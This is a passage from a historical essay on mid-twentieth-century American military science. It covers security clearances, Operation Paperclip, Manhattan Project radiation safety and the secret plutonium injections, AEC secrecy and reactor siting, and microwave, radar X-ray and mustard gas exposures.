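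The Second World War explains only a limited part of this, because the steepest growth came after Sputnik and depended on new money. Gross and Sampat found no sign that counties with more OSRD research went on to produce more PhDs, though they warn that their measure may have been too coarse to detect an effect in fields such as electrical engineering.

### Who was left out

Many researchers missed out on war work for reasons other than failing a security check. MIT, Harvard and Caltech together received nearly half of OSRD's funding, and Kilgore complained that the agency had neglected scientists at smaller institutions. Women made up 36 percent of the Rad Lab's workforce in 1945, but mostly in clerical and technical jobs. The historian Margaret Rossiter concluded that OSRD "grossly underutilized its women scientists" and often gave qualified ones administrative work.

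Clearances could also exclude people a laboratory wanted. In early 1942 the Navy refused to clear Arthur Compton, one of the main scientists working on fission, because he had signed petitions that it considered too radical. Bush overruled the Navy in a letter of 28 February, which Wellerstein summarizes in *Documents from Restricted Data*. Newspapers and journals had already speculated so much about fission that the subject could not stay completely secret. Bush therefore thought it might be safer to bring doubtful scientists into the project, bind them with an oath and watch them than to leave them outside, free to talk. If it looked as though a bomb could be built soon, he wrote, the government should take in "practically every physicist in the country" who knew the subject.

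For Bush, a clearance was partly a way to control people who already knew too much. General Groves made a similar choice in July 1943, when he ordered a clearance for Robert Oppenheimer, despite security officers' concerns about his Communist associations, because he considered him essential to the bomb. Scientists inside the project gave up some privacy in return. For example, agents secretly followed Niels Bohr and his son.

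Outsiders who worked out the secret on their own came under suspicion. In early 1945, seven Indian scientists on an official visit asked to tour the uranium enrichment plant in Tennessee. Security officers looked for a leak, but the visitors said they had deduced what the Americans were doing.

After the war the government had less reason to make exceptions, and security checks spread. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 required an FBI investigation before anyone could see Restricted Data. In 1949 Congress extended these investigations to students on Atomic Energy Commission fellowships, including those whose research was not secret. President Eisenhower's Executive Order 10450 of 1953 required agencies to find that employing someone was "clearly consistent with the interests of the national security", a test that a person could fail without having done anything disloyal.

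### Oppenheimer and Qian

Oppenheimer's case is the best known. By 1953 he was advising the government on nuclear weapons and had opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. That December the Atomic Energy Commission suspended his clearance, citing his past Communist associations and his conduct over the hydrogen bomb. A three-member board heard the case in April and May 1954. It found him loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance, and in June the commissioners agreed, four to one. The dissenter was Henry Smyth, who had written the official history of the bomb. Groves had access to much of the evidence about Oppenheimer's associations when he cleared him in 1943.

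The decision came one day before Oppenheimer's consulting contract was due to expire. It ended his role as a government adviser, but he remained director of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, a private research centre. In 2022 the Energy Department vacated the decision because the process had been unfair.

Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket scientist at Caltech, had held a clearance during the war and helped to found the university's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. In 1950 the Army withdrew his clearance after the FBI accused him of having belonged to the Communist Party in the 1930s, which he denied. He then tried to leave for China. Officials detained him for about two weeks and kept him from leaving the country for five years because of what he knew, even though the immigration service had ordered his deportation. He left in 1955, during negotiations over Americans held in China,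 and went on to lead the Chinese missile programme. His case is a precedent in debates about foreign-born AI researchers.

How much the United States lost is uncertain. Qian brought China rare expertise and trained many of its engineers, but the Soviet Union also supplied missiles and technical help in the late 1950s. China would probably have built missiles without him, though perhaps more slowly.

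Oppenheimer and Qian were unusually prominent, which is partly why their cases became famous, and neither case shows how often clearance requirements damaged ordinary careers. Measuring the wider effect would require tracking the later careers of everyone who applied, including those refused, and counting the people who never applied because they expected a refusal. The evidence on OSRD's contracts and patents is much more complete, so it is easier to say which places gained from the war than which scientists lost.

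### Operation Paperclip

The United States recruited former Nazis while it was excluding suspected Communists. Under Operation Paperclip, which began in 1945, it brought over more than 1,600 German and Austrian scientists, engineers and technicians. It wanted their knowledge of rockets, aircraft and other weapons, and it wanted to keep the Soviet Union from recruiting them. President Truman's 1946 policy barred anyone who had been more than a nominal Nazi, but the intelligence agency that ran the programme rewrote some recruits' files to get them approved.

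The most famous recruit was Wernher von Braun, who had led the development of the V-2 rocket. He had belonged to the Nazi Party and the SS, and concentration camp prisoners had built his rockets in conditions that killed thousands of them. Qian had questioned him in Germany in 1945, as a member of an American technical mission. Von Braun later developed missiles for the US Army and then led the team that built the Saturn V, which took astronauts to the Moon.

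Qian's and von Braun's careers contrast sharply, but two cases can't establish a general rule about whom the government would accept. Paperclip does show that officials could set aside a disqualifying past when they badly wanted someone's skills, as Bush and Groves had already done with Compton and Oppenheimer. The tolerance did not always last. Arthur Rudolph, a V-2 production manager who later ran the Saturn V programme, left the United States in 1984 and gave up his citizenship to avoid a case over his treatment of forced labourers.

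## How did the atomic programme treat safety during and after the war?

The Manhattan Project exposed far more people to radiation than any earlier work had, and its scientists knew almost nothing about how plutonium would affect the human body. Its managers set up a health organization before the first reactor ran and adopted exposure limits that peacetime experts had recommended. They also approved secret injections of plutonium into hospital patients. After the war, officials at the civilian agency that took over the programme hid those injections to avoid lawsuits, while the agency was also working out how to make reactors safe.

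### Exposure limits and a new profession

Before the war, radiation had injured enough people for doctors to take it seriously. In the 1920s, workers who painted watch dials with radium licked their brushes to a point, and many later developed cancer or bone disease in the jaw. In 1934 an American committee of X-ray and radium specialists proposed a "tolerance dose" of 0.1 roentgen a day for the whole body, which they considered generally safe. A roentgen measures X-rays or gamma rays by the ionization they cause, and for these rays it equals one rem, a later unit that measures biological effect. In 1941 the committee added a limit of 0.1 microgram for radium lodged in the body. The committee had no legal authority and relied on its members' reputations.

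The Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, which designed the first reactors, created a Health Division in mid-1942 under Robert Stone, a radiologist from the University of California. According to *The Principles of Radiation Protection*, a chapter in an official history of nuclear regulation, the division adopted the 1934 limit for radiation from outside the body and aimed to keep radioactive substances from entering the body at all.

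The atomic programme's staff studied the biological effects of radiation and developed better instruments for measuring it. They called this work "health physics", and by the mid-1950s it was a profession with its own society. The *General Medical Program Supplement*, part of the Army's history of the project, lists related research at universities and companies on subjects including genetics and blood.

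The official historians credit the project with a "remarkable safety record", given its haste and unfamiliar materials. That judgement seems fair for immediate injuries, since acute radiation killed only two researchers. It is less convincing for long-term harm, because cancers can take decades to appear, and for most of the war nobody could measure how much plutonium a worker had absorbed.

### Two deaths at Los Alamos

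Both researchers died after criticality accidents. A lump of plutonium becomes critical when each fission causes, on average, one more, sustaining the chain reaction. This depends on the amount of metal, its shape and what surrounds it. Some materials reflect escaping neutrons back into the plutonium, so a lump that is safe on its own can become critical when someone brings a reflector close. In a laboratory this produces an intense burst of radiation but no nuclear explosion, because the metal heats up and expands, stopping the reaction.

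On 21 August 1945, Harry Daghlian, a 24-year-old physicist, was stacking tungsten carbide bricks around a plutonium core to see how close it came to critical. He dropped the last brick onto the core and pushed it away, but he had already received a dose commonly estimated at about 500 rem, and he died 25 days later.

On 21 May 1946 Louis Slotin was demonstrating a similar experiment with the same core. He was using a screwdriver to hold the upper half of a beryllium shell slightly open when the screwdriver slipped and the shell closed. Slotin received about 2,100 rem, roughly what the project's daily limit would have allowed over 57 years, and died nine days later. Seven other people in the room received smaller doses and survived.

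Wartime urgency does not explain either accident well, because both happened after the main reason for hurrying had gone. The first came six days after Japan announced its surrender, and the second came nine months later. Los Alamos physicists were still working by hand, close to the core. After Slotin's death, the laboratory moved such experiments to machines that operators controlled from about a quarter of a mile away.

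### The plutonium injections

Plutonium gives off alpha particles, which are too weak to reach vital tissue from outside the body but do damage once the metal is inside. In January 1944 Glenn Seaborg, one of the chemists who discovered plutonium, warned Stone that a milligram or less might be very harmful and urged him to have someone trace how the metal moves through the body. Stone replied that tracer studies on humans had "long since been planned".

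That August a vial holding the laboratory's entire supply of plutonium, 10 milligrams, burst in the face of Don Mastick, a young chemist at Los Alamos, and he swallowed some of the contents. Louis Hempelmann, the health director, pumped Mastick's stomach and told him to recover the plutonium from what came up. But Hempelmann had no way to tell how much was still in Mastick's body. Oppenheimer authorized research on the problem within weeks, though he wanted any biological studies done elsewhere if possible.

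The need became more urgent in March 1945, when urine samples suggested that some workers were near or above the limit for plutonium in the body. Hempelmann recommended injecting a hospital patient with one to ten micrograms and measuring how much the patient excreted. The results would let doctors estimate the plutonium in a worker's body from a urine sample. Oppenheimer forwarded the plan with his "personal endorsement".

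The fullest account of what followed is the 1995 report of the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments (ACHRE), which President Bill Clinton appointed in 1994. Between April 1945 and July 1947, doctors injected 18 patients with plutonium: eleven at the University of Rochester, three at the University of Chicago, three at the University of California and one at Oak Ridge. The Nuclear Museum also counts six people injected with uranium, five with polonium and at least one with americium.

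The first patient given plutonium, a construction worker in hospital after a car accident, received 4.7 micrograms. Other doses were much larger. The House Subcommittee on Energy Conservation and Power's *Markey Releases Report on Three Decades of Radiation Experiments on U.S. Citizens* (1986) put the highest at 98 times the amount then recognized as the body's limit.

The doctors had good reason to expect no immediate illness, and apparently none occurred. They knew from the radium painters that cancer might follow ten or twenty years later, and thought they could avoid this by choosing patients who would die sooner. Wright Langham, a Los Alamos scientist, helped turn the results into a model for estimating the amount of plutonium in the body, and laboratories have used versions of it ever since.

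The patients had nothing to gain, and most probably did not know what was happening. In 1974, Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) investigators examined 16 of the 18 medical charts and found evidence of consent in only one, the last patient's. Oral testimony suggested that doctors had told the Chicago and California patients something. The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments (ACHRE) later concluded that the Rochester and California patients never learned that they were in an experiment that could not help them. When researchers followed up three survivors in 1973, they deliberately left two uninformed and misled the third.

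The war's role in this is harder to determine. Doctors in the 1940s often experimented on patients without asking them, including in studies that offered no medical benefit. Wartime secrecy made it even more difficult to give patients an honest explanation, since even the name "plutonium" was classified. But the injections continued for almost two years after the government published the name in August 1945.

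### Setting a limit for plutonium in private

While doctors were collecting this evidence, officials had to decide how much plutonium a worker could safely have in the body. They started from the limit for radium and adjusted it as they learned more from animal experiments.

| Date | Limit for plutonium in the body | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 1943 to spring 1945 | 5 micrograms | Energy of its radiation compared with radium's |
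| Spring 1945 | 1 microgram | Plutonium settled in a more sensitive part of the bone |
| September 1949 (proposed) | 0.1 microgram | Plutonium appeared up to 15 times as toxic as radium |
| January 1950 | 0.5 microgram | New calculation from radium and animal data |

Concern about money and liability entered these decisions early. When Langham supported the 1-microgram limit in May 1945, he wrote that it would take care of "the medico-legal aspect" as well as reduce the chance of poisoning someone. At a conference in 1949, American, British and Canadian experts proposed a limit of 0.1 microgram. Langham objected in writing that it might add millions of dollars to the cost of new buildings at Los Alamos. He also gave scientific reasons for thinking it too strict, and said the laboratory would curtail its work if staff safety reasonably required it. Four days later, he and four other specialists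 met in Washington without keeping minutes, and the AEC's head of biology and medicine authorized 0.5 microgram.

The new figure may have been sound, since it was still in use in 1995, although scientists had changed how they derived it. But no outsider could examine the original reasoning at the time.

Experts outside the government had more influence over limits on external radiation. The old committee of X-ray specialists reorganized in 1946 as the National Committee on Radiation Protection. Geneticists had found that even small doses caused mutations in fruit flies, so the committee replaced the term "tolerance dose" with "maximum permissible dose" to avoid implying that any dose was certainly harmless. By 1948 it had agreed to halve the limit, and ten years later it cut the limit by another two thirds, to an average of 5 rem a year. The AEC followed the committee's recommendations.

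The committee accepted some government members and a little AEC money for travel, but resisted AEC control. In February 1947 the AEC asked to review a handbook on X-ray safety in case it contained Restricted Data. The committee offered to submit sensitive material about atomic energy but refused to submit material on subjects outside the AEC's jurisdiction, and the AEC gave way.

### Hiding experiments to avoid lawsuits

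The AEC took over from the Army on 1 January 1947. A few weeks earlier, Hymer Friedell, the project's former deputy medical director, recommended declassifying a report on two of the Chicago patients. He thought it revealed nothing the rules protected.

ACHRE's *The AEC's Reaction* recounts that a declassification officer overruled him on 28 February. The officer called the report "the most dangerous" because it described injecting people with plutonium and did not say they had consented. Publishing it might expose the government to "a devastating lawsuit". The AEC's Medical Division and its public relations staff agreed. In July the heads of biology and health at Argonne National Laboratory said releasing the reports would not harm the national interest, but the AEC still refused.

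On 17 April 1947 Colonel O. G. Haywood of the AEC made this a general policy. He wanted no document released that mentioned experiments on humans and "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits", as The Harvard Crimson's *Official Denied Existence of Gov't Radiation* quotes him. At first the declassification staff also applied his order to ordinary workplace safety information, including routine checks on plant workers and accidental exposures, according to ACHRE. In May another colonel told them to withhold only information about experiments in which someone had deliberately put material into a person's body.

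Also in April 1947, the AEC's general manager, Carroll Wilson, set rules for future experiments. Researchers had to expect that a treatment might help the patient, and two doctors had to certify in writing that the patient understood and agreed. In November he required "informed consent in writing". These rules were strict for the time, but they also gave officials a reason for secrecy, because the AEC would declassify only experiments that complied, and none of the 17 injections given before the rules had complied.

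Langham and the Rochester doctors wrote a full account of the injections in 1950, which the AEC classified "Confidential" and circulated only to a limited group. Plutonium laboratories based much of their safety practice on its data, but the public could not obtain it until 1971. Also in 1950, Joseph Hamilton, who had run the California injections, warned the AEC's medical chief that new experiments on people would attract criticism. He wrote that they had "a little of the Buchenwald touch", referring to the Nazi concentration camp, according to Deseret News' *1950 Memo Said N-Experiments Were Nazi-Like* (1993). His letter is evidence against the defence that nobody then saw anything wrong, although it concerned proposed experiments and he wrote it after the last plutonium injection.

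The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments concluded that the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had kept the plutonium injections secret because of public relations and legal liability, and evidently not for national security. Congress had given the AEC secrecy powers to protect weapons information, but within months officials had used them to shield the agency from embarrassment and lawsuits. The committee's final report, published in October 1995, recommended that the government apologize to the subjects of such experiments, or their families, and compensate them where officials had concealed information for these reasons.

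### The Reactor Safeguard Committee

One reactor accident could contaminate a city, a danger that X-ray specialists had never faced. Engineers therefore could not learn from failures as they had with cars and aircraft. In June 1947 the AEC appointed a Reactor Safeguard Committee of leading experts, chaired by Edward Teller, to judge the hazards of its reactors.

Teller called the committee's method a "simple procedure". Designers had to imagine the worst possible accident and show how they would prevent it, and then the committee tried to think of something worse. If it succeeded, the designers had to revise their analysis. The committee's first engineer thought safeguards should rest on experience, which nobody had yet, and he resigned after one meeting, officially because he was too busy. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* describes how experts spent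 decades trying to calculate the probability of an accident, and relied in the meantime on cautious design and several layers of protection.

Colleagues impatient for new reactors called Teller's group the "Committee for Reactor Prevention", but it had real influence. By 1951 every contractor had to submit a report on the hazards of a planned reactor, usually before the AEC decided whether to build it. The report covered the reactor's safety devices, local earthquakes, weather and drainage, and the number of people living nearby. But the committee could only advise, and the commissioners did not ask it how to weigh safety against the rest of their programme, which they considered their own decision.

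The committee's best-known rule, from 1948, set the distance between a reactor and the public. It assumed an accident in which half of the radioactive fission products escaped in a cloud, allowed for the weather and the time people needed to leave, and gave this result:

radius of the exclusion area in miles = 0.01 × √(reactor power in kilowatts)

Power here means the reactor's heat output. For a small reactor of 10 megawatts, or 10,000 kilowatts, the square root is 100 and the radius is 1 mile. A large plant that generates 1,000 megawatts of electricity produces about three times as much heat, or 3 million kilowatts. The square root is about 1,730, so the radius is about 17 miles. The area grows in proportion to the power, so the small reactor needs about 3 square miles and the large plant about 940.

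The official historians call this formula extremely conservative, but it allowed a person at the boundary to receive 300 roentgens in the worst accident. That was an extremely severe dose, 3,000 times the wartime daily limit for workers. The committee also wanted a zone beyond the boundary without large towns or important industries. It gave no formula for that zone because local winds, water and geology varied too much.

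The rule suited government reactors in the deserts of Washington State and Idaho, but electricity companies wanted to build near their customers to save on transmission lines. Engineers' alternative was to enclose the reactor. General Electric built a large steel shell around one at West Milton, New York, to contain any release, because it stood within 30 miles of three cities. Nearly all later American power reactors had some form of containment.

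The AEC gradually came to rely on containment structures instead of distance, but it had no standard for how much closer to people a reactor with a given structure could be built, so it judged each site separately. Its guides of April 1962 required companies to calculate an exclusion area, a surrounding zone with few enough residents to evacuate or otherwise protect, and a distance to the nearest town of more than 25,000 people, according to a press release kept by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which later took over reactor regulation. Commercial pressure had helped to weaken the distance rule, but containment did provide real protection. When a reactor core partly melted at Three Mile Island in 1979, the containment held in most of the dangerous material.

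### Promoting and regulating nuclear power

In 1954 Congress told the AEC both to encourage a private nuclear industry and to regulate its safety. Members had considered separate agencies, but few experts were available to staff them, and members feared that two agencies would work against each other on a new technology. Willard Libby, a chemist and AEC commissioner, said in 1955 that the "great hazard" was that unnecessary regulation would end atomic power before it got started.

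The conflict became public in 1956. The safety committee, by then called the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, said it lacked enough information to be sure that a new type of reactor planned near Detroit would be safe there. The AEC approved construction anyway and withheld the committee's report. Senator Clinton Anderson responded by adding safety provisions to a bill limiting companies' liability for accidents, which the industry badly wanted. From 1957, the AEC had to publish the committee's reports on reactor applications and hold public hearings.

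The AEC's general manager had objected that publication might make the experts less candid and that hearings would cause delay. Representative Chet Holifield thought the bill was too weak and proposed that an adverse report should prevent the AEC from issuing a licence. The House overwhelmingly rejected his amendment, so the AEC could still ignore the committee's advice, although that advice was now public.

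The same conflict affected what the AEC told people about fallout, the radioactive dust from bomb tests. In 1954 an American test contaminated a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*. Ralph Lapp, a physicist and writer, worked out the fallout pattern from a speech by Libby and data from Japanese scientists, and published it before the AEC released its own report in February 1955. At congressional hearings in 1957, Libby acknowledged that security had sometimes delayed the release of fallout data, but said the agency had published all the significant information except certain facts about intelligence and weapon design.

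Several other witnesses praised the AEC for funding independent research, but two geneticists complained that it neglected the biological effects of radiation. Walter Selove, a physicist who spoke for the Federation of American Scientists, argued that an agency responsible for building weapons would tend to understate the danger of testing them. The official historians largely agree with him. They found that the AEC published much valuable data but consistently interpreted it in the most reassuring way, and that this damaged its credibility even though most scientists thought existing fallout levels were fairly insignificant.

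During the 1960s critics attacked the AEC's rules on radiation, reactor safety and the location of plants. By 1974 supporters of nuclear power also wanted a separate regulator, because doubts about the AEC were hurting the industry. On 11 October that year President Gerald Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act. The act split the commission into the NRC, which took over regulation, and the Energy Research and Development Administration, which became part of the Department of Energy in 1977 (Wellock and Boyle, *Atomic Fission*, 2025). Both agencies opened on 19 January 1975.

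The NRC (2014) credits the split of the AEC with "ensuring credible oversight of the nuclear industry", though the agency has an obvious interest in that judgement. The split came only after twenty years of pressure, which depended on openness. The AEC had declassified civilian nuclear power technology by 1959, so outside scientists could challenge its safety decisions. Weapons plants remained largely secret, and the 1974 Act left them outside the NRC's control. They had no independent safety body until Congress created one in 1988, and it could make recommendations but not issue orders.

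### Sharing safety technology with rivals

Secrecy could also keep safety technology from other countries, even where an accident or an unauthorized launch would have endangered Americans too. In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding compares American dealings with the Soviet Union, Russia, China and Pakistan. He argues that sharing safety technology depended on its complexity as well as on political will. A government can share a simple safety idea by describing it, but sharing a complex system requires engineers from both countries to work together, which takes trust and risks revealing how the weapons work.

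The permissive action link is a coded lock that stops anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorization. In the early 1960s, American officials spoke openly about these locks, partly so that the Soviet Union would adopt something similar. Soviet engineers could develop their own version without seeing an American one.

Later locks were built into the warhead's design, so explaining them in detail could expose American secrets, and fitting them to another country's weapons could require that country to reveal its own. The United States declined to share them with China in the 1990s or with Pakistan after 2001, although it helped Pakistan guard its weapons in other ways. By contrast, American and Russian weapons scientists built working relationships after the Cold War and cooperated for years on protecting nuclear material in Russia.

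Four relationships are too few to separate the effect of complexity from that of politics. Russia was also friendlier in the 1990s and needed the money, and American lawyers worried that helping Pakistan with its warheads would violate the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. But Ding's explanation fits the American decision to tell the Soviet Union, its main Cold War enemy, about the basic lock while withholding the advanced versions from Pakistan, an ally it was paying.

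## What happened to safety in radar, chemical and biological work?

The atomic programme could start from peacetime limits on exposure to X-rays and radium, but radar engineers had no limit for microwaves because nobody before the war had produced them at strengths that caused concern. The US Army and Navy had known since the First World War what mustard gas does to people, but they secretly exposed thousands of their own men to it. Camp Detrick, the Army's biological weapons laboratory in Maryland, protected its staff much better, and its methods for preventing infection are now standard in civilian laboratories.

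### Wartime studies of radar operators

Microwaves heat the body as they heat food, and rumours soon spread among radar operators that the beams caused baldness and sterility. In 1942 the military asked the Navy's medical bureau for advice. Cook, Steneck and colleagues recount in *Early Research on the Biological Effects of Microwave Radiation* (1980) that a radio engineer replied that the beam was harmless. He thought the only danger came from weak X-rays from the tubes, which simple shielding would stop. NDRC's radar division reasoned that the most powerful sets delivered about as much energy as diathermy, a treatment in which doctors warm tissue with radio waves.

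The services then ran three small studies. A Navy doctor followed more than forty civilian radar workers for a year and found headaches and flushing but no injuries. The Army Air Forces exposed thirteen guinea pigs for three hours a day over about seven weeks and saw no effect. A study of airmen's blood found significantly more immature red cells in the exposed men, but the researchers called the counts normal. All three studies appeared in medical journals by 1946, so outside doctors could read them. But the Army had commissioned its animal study to calm its operators, and all three were too small to detect a rare or slow injury.

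### Cataracts in dogs and technicians

After the war, doctors hoped to use microwaves for diathermy, the heating of tissue as a treatment, but in 1948 the Mayo Clinic reported that microwaves caused cataracts in dogs. University of Iowa physiologists found cataracts in rabbits and dogs, and damaged testicles in rats. They had examined these organs because the lens and the testicles have few blood vessels to carry heat away. Collins Radio, which hoped to transmit electric power by microwave, had paid for the Iowa work. One of its engineers urged that someone set a limit "before anyone is injured".

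Few doctors noticed the danger from radar. In 1952 the *Journal of the American Medical Association* told a reader that radar could not cause cataracts. The same year, two doctors in New Mexico described a 32-year-old technician who had developed cataracts after working with a microwave generator and sometimes looking straight into the antenna. Later accounts put the power reaching his body at about 100 milliwatts per square centimetre (mW/cm²).

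John McLaughlin, a medical consultant to Hughes Aircraft, found an estimated 75 to 100 cases of abnormal bleeding among the company's roughly 6,000 workers. He also collected reports of leukaemia and brain tumours from other companies. He suspected microwaves but had no comparison group, so his figures can't establish that radar caused the illnesses. The figures still alarmed people, and his report circulated widely and helped push the Navy to call a conference in April 1953. Participants there worried about morale and press coverage as well as health.

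Lockheed compared 226 radar workers with 88 other employees. Twelve of the radar workers and one of the others had eye abnormalities, but the company's doctors attributed eleven of the twelve cases to causes other than radar. They also found unusual blood counts among the radar workers, which they later attributed to how a laboratory technician had read the samples. Cook and colleagues could not find the internal reports behind these explanations, so outsiders still cannot check them.

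### Where 10 milliwatts came from

The Navy conference first settled on 100 mW/cm² as a safe level. Herman Schwan, a German-trained biophysicist at the University of Pennsylvania, wrote to the Navy that year proposing 10 mW/cm² instead. According to the National Academy of Engineering's *Herman Paul Schwan* (2007), his letter became the basis for exposure limits in the United States and elsewhere.

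Schwan asked how much extra heat a body could get rid of. In a historical chapter of *Microwaves and Thermoregulation* (Adair, 1983), he explained that American limits aimed to keep the absorbed power below the heat a resting body produces, or below about 40 percent of it. The absorbed power is:

absorbed power = area of the body facing the beam × beam intensity × relative absorption

Relative absorption is the ratio of the power a body absorbs to the power that falls on it. As a rough example, an adult facing a beam presents about 0.75 square metres. At the limit of 10 mW/cm², or 100 watts per square metre, about 75 watts fall on the body. Schwan's early models put relative absorption at about 0.4 for longer microwaves, so the body absorbs about 30 watts. A resting adult produces about 80 watts of heat, so the beam adds just under 40 percent. At 100 mW/cm², the body would have to shed an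 extra 300 watts.

The calculation treats the body as a single object that warms evenly, but the eye can overheat while the rest of the body stays cool. It also assumes that a body can't absorb more power than falls on it. Schwan's own work in the early 1960s showed that it can when the person's height is about half the wavelength. For an adult, this happens at wavelengths of about 3.5 metres, which are longer than microwaves but within the range that the American limit eventually covered. Later models put relative absorption at 4 or more in such cases. The body in the example would then absorb 300 watts instead of 30 from the same beam.

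The military could also defend 10 mW/cm² as a tenth of the exposure that seemed to have injured the technician. Two large contractors based their limits on the same injury but chose much wider safety margins. The table compares their limits with the Soviet one, using figures from Cook and colleagues and from the U.S. Department of Energy's *A Study of Federal Microwave Standards* (1980).

| Who set the limit | Limit (mW/cm²) | Margin |
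|---|---|---|
| US military, mid-1950s | 10 | A tenth of the level thought to injure |
| General Electric, 1954 | 1 | A hundredth of that level |
| Bell Telephone Laboratories, 1953 | 0.1 | A thousandth of that level |
| Soviet Union, for a full working day | 0.01 | A tenth of the lowest level thought to have any effect |

Nobody had evidence for choosing a safety margin of ten over one of a thousand. The larger margin would have meant a limit of 0.1, which would have been much harder for the military to meet because it had to operate powerful radars around its own people.

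### The Tri-Service programme

From 1957 to 1960, the Army, Navy and Air Force paid universities to study microwave hazards because more powerful radars were on the way, including those for the early-warning line across the Arctic. The research became known as the Tri-Service programme. Its main organizer, Colonel George Knauf of the Air Force, admitted that he had no answer to the question his people were asking: "What effect will this energy have on man?"

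Researchers exposed animals to microwaves at several frequencies and described the damage. Most used more than 100 mW/cm², to be sure of seeing an effect, and kept the exposures short. At that strength heating masked any subtler effect, and when they turned the power down the damage usually disappeared. This was reasonable evidence that brief exposure at 10 mW/cm² did not burn people, but it was of little use for judging the risk to technicians who worked near radars for eight hours a day over many years.

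Some results cast doubt on the military exposure limit. Two Navy researchers found testicular damage in rats at 5 mW/cm², half the limit, though they judged it reversible and compared it to the effect of hot baths. Russell Carpenter produced cataracts in rabbits with repeated exposures at 80 mW/cm² and thought the damage accumulated. A study of microwave workers found more early lens changes among them than in a control group. But at the last conference, in 1960, Knauf said he had seen nothing to "shake our faith in the validity of this arbitrary safe exposure level". The programme ended soon afterwards, although Schwan and other researchers had expected to continue.

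Critics later accused the military of suppressing evidence. Cook and colleagues found no sign of this, and the programme did publish its conference papers. They argue that the services wanted a number they could use and stopped funding the research once they believed they had one. The published work was also poor. According to the U.S. Department of Energy, three quarters of the papers left out basic details such as the frequency or the kind of animal, so other scientists could not have repeated the experiments.

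In 1966 a committee of the national standards body recommended an American limit of 10 mW/cm². The Navy had asked for the committee, and Schwan had chaired it. The federal workplace safety agency adopted the limit in 1971 without a hearing, as its rules allowed, but treated it as advisory. Steneck, Cook and colleagues (1980), in *The Origins of U.S. Safety Standards for Microwave Radiation*, concluded that the people who set the limit did not expect it to harm anyone, but were thinking about national defence and barely discussed the general public, who still had no limit of their own in 1980. The military and its contractors also restricted what they told outsiders because they feared lawsuits, as the Atomic Energy Commission had.

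### The Soviet limit

Soviet doctors started from workers' complaints. From 1953 to 1966, a Moscow institute examined more than 1,000 people who worked with microwaves and reported headaches, fatigue, insomnia and changes in heart rate. It put the lowest exposure that affected them at 1 mW/cm² for an hour. Spreading that dose over a ten-hour day gives 0.1 mW/cm², and a tenfold safety margin lowers this to 0.01 mW/cm², a thousandth of the American figure. The limit for the public was ten times lower still.

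The limits differed partly because American officials looked for the level that caused injury and set theirs some way below it, while Soviet officials treated any departure from normal as a hazard. Soviet officials also seem to have regarded their limits partly as goals and tolerated some excess, so actual exposures in the two countries' workplaces may have differed by less than a factor of a thousand.

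American scientists complained that Soviet researchers seldom explained in their papers how they had measured exposure, and some attempts to repeat the experiments gave different results. Headaches and fatigue are also common among people who have never been near a radar, and workers who had to report symptoms to a factory doctor every year may have noticed more of them. But the Soviet researchers had followed people in real workplaces for a decade, which hardly anyone in the United States had done.

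Later research has mostly supported the American view that heat does the damage. In 2015 the German government cited reviews by the World Health Organization and European committees that had found no harm below current limits. These findings do not show that the limit chosen in the 1950s was right, and by 1980 American standards officials were already considering a limit of 1 mW/cm² for the frequencies the human body absorbs best.

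### Germany's radar technicians

The X-rays that the Navy's adviser had mentioned in 1942 turned out to matter more. High-voltage tubes in a radar transmitter produce them as a by-product, and a technician who opens the housing while the set is running is no longer shielded from them. In the late 1990s, evidence grew that these X-rays had harmed soldiers and civilian staff in both the West and East German forces between 1955 and 1990.

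People seeking compensation had to prove that radar had caused their illness, but the armed forces had kept few records of exposure. An official inquiry in 2001, quoted in the newsletter Strahlentelex, found that the forces had made no systematic effort to find out about past working conditions. It said that officials tended to block claims because they feared setting precedents.

In 2002, at parliament's request, the defence ministry appointed an independent commission, which reported in July 2003. The commission could not reconstruct each person's dose decades later, so it proposed that claimants should qualify if they had done certain jobs on certain radars and later developed a malignant tumour or a cataract. It thought only these illnesses were likely enough to have been caused by the X-rays.

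By June 2006, the German armed forces had accepted 679 of 3,500 claims, or about 19 percent, according to the parliamentary research service's *Gesundheitliche Schädigungen bei leiblichen Kindern strahlenexponierter Soldaten aus europäischen Ländern* (2013). A hardship fund set up in 2012 approved 20 of its first 39 radar applications and granted about €250,000 in total. The government told parliament in *Gesundheitliche Schädigungen durch militärische Radaranlagen* (2015) that it had asked 26 radar manufacturers to contribute and that only a few had done so.

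The criteria could change as the science did. After a medical advisory board decided in 2011 that radiation might cause one form of leukaemia, officials reopened about 30 cases and recommended accepting more than half. But they refused to make the armed forces prove that radar had not caused an illness. *Unterschätzte Gesundheitsgefährdung von Radarpersonal* (Elektrosmog-Report, 2016) describes critics who argue that the commission ignored the combined effect of X-rays and microwaves. The low acceptance rate doesn't show how many people radar harmed, because some claimants had illnesses or jobs outside the criteria and others could not document the work they had done.

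American specialists had discussed the X-ray hazard from radar by 1953, and the remedy was inexpensive. But for decades the German forces had no one assigned to measure and record the exposure.

### Mustard gas

Mustard gas is an oily liquid whose vapour blisters the skin, eyes and lungs. Both sides in the Second World War stockpiled it. American researchers wanted protective clothing and ointments for soldiers, and the services tested these on their own men. The Institute of Medicine's *Veterans at Risk* (1993) found that the programme had used about 60,000 servicemen as subjects. Most had a drop of the agent placed on the skin, but at least 4,000 had much heavier exposures, in gas chambers or on contaminated ground.

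In the chamber tests, men wearing gas masks and treated clothing stayed in the vapour for an hour or more. In one version they went back daily, or every other day, until their skin reddened, a sign that the clothing had failed. Recruiters offered extra leave and often did not explain what the tests involved. Officers then ordered the men never to talk about the tests, and some men remembered being threatened with military prison.

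Most kept silent, as ordered, for more than forty years. They could not tell their doctors what they had breathed, and when they applied for compensation they had no records to support their claims. The military did not monitor their health, although doctors knew by 1933 that mustard gas could cause lasting illness. The Institute of Medicine reviewed almost 2,000 papers and other documents and described the literature on long-term effects as "stunted", but it found enough evidence to link mustard gas to cancers of the skin and respiratory tract, chronic lung disease and eye damage.

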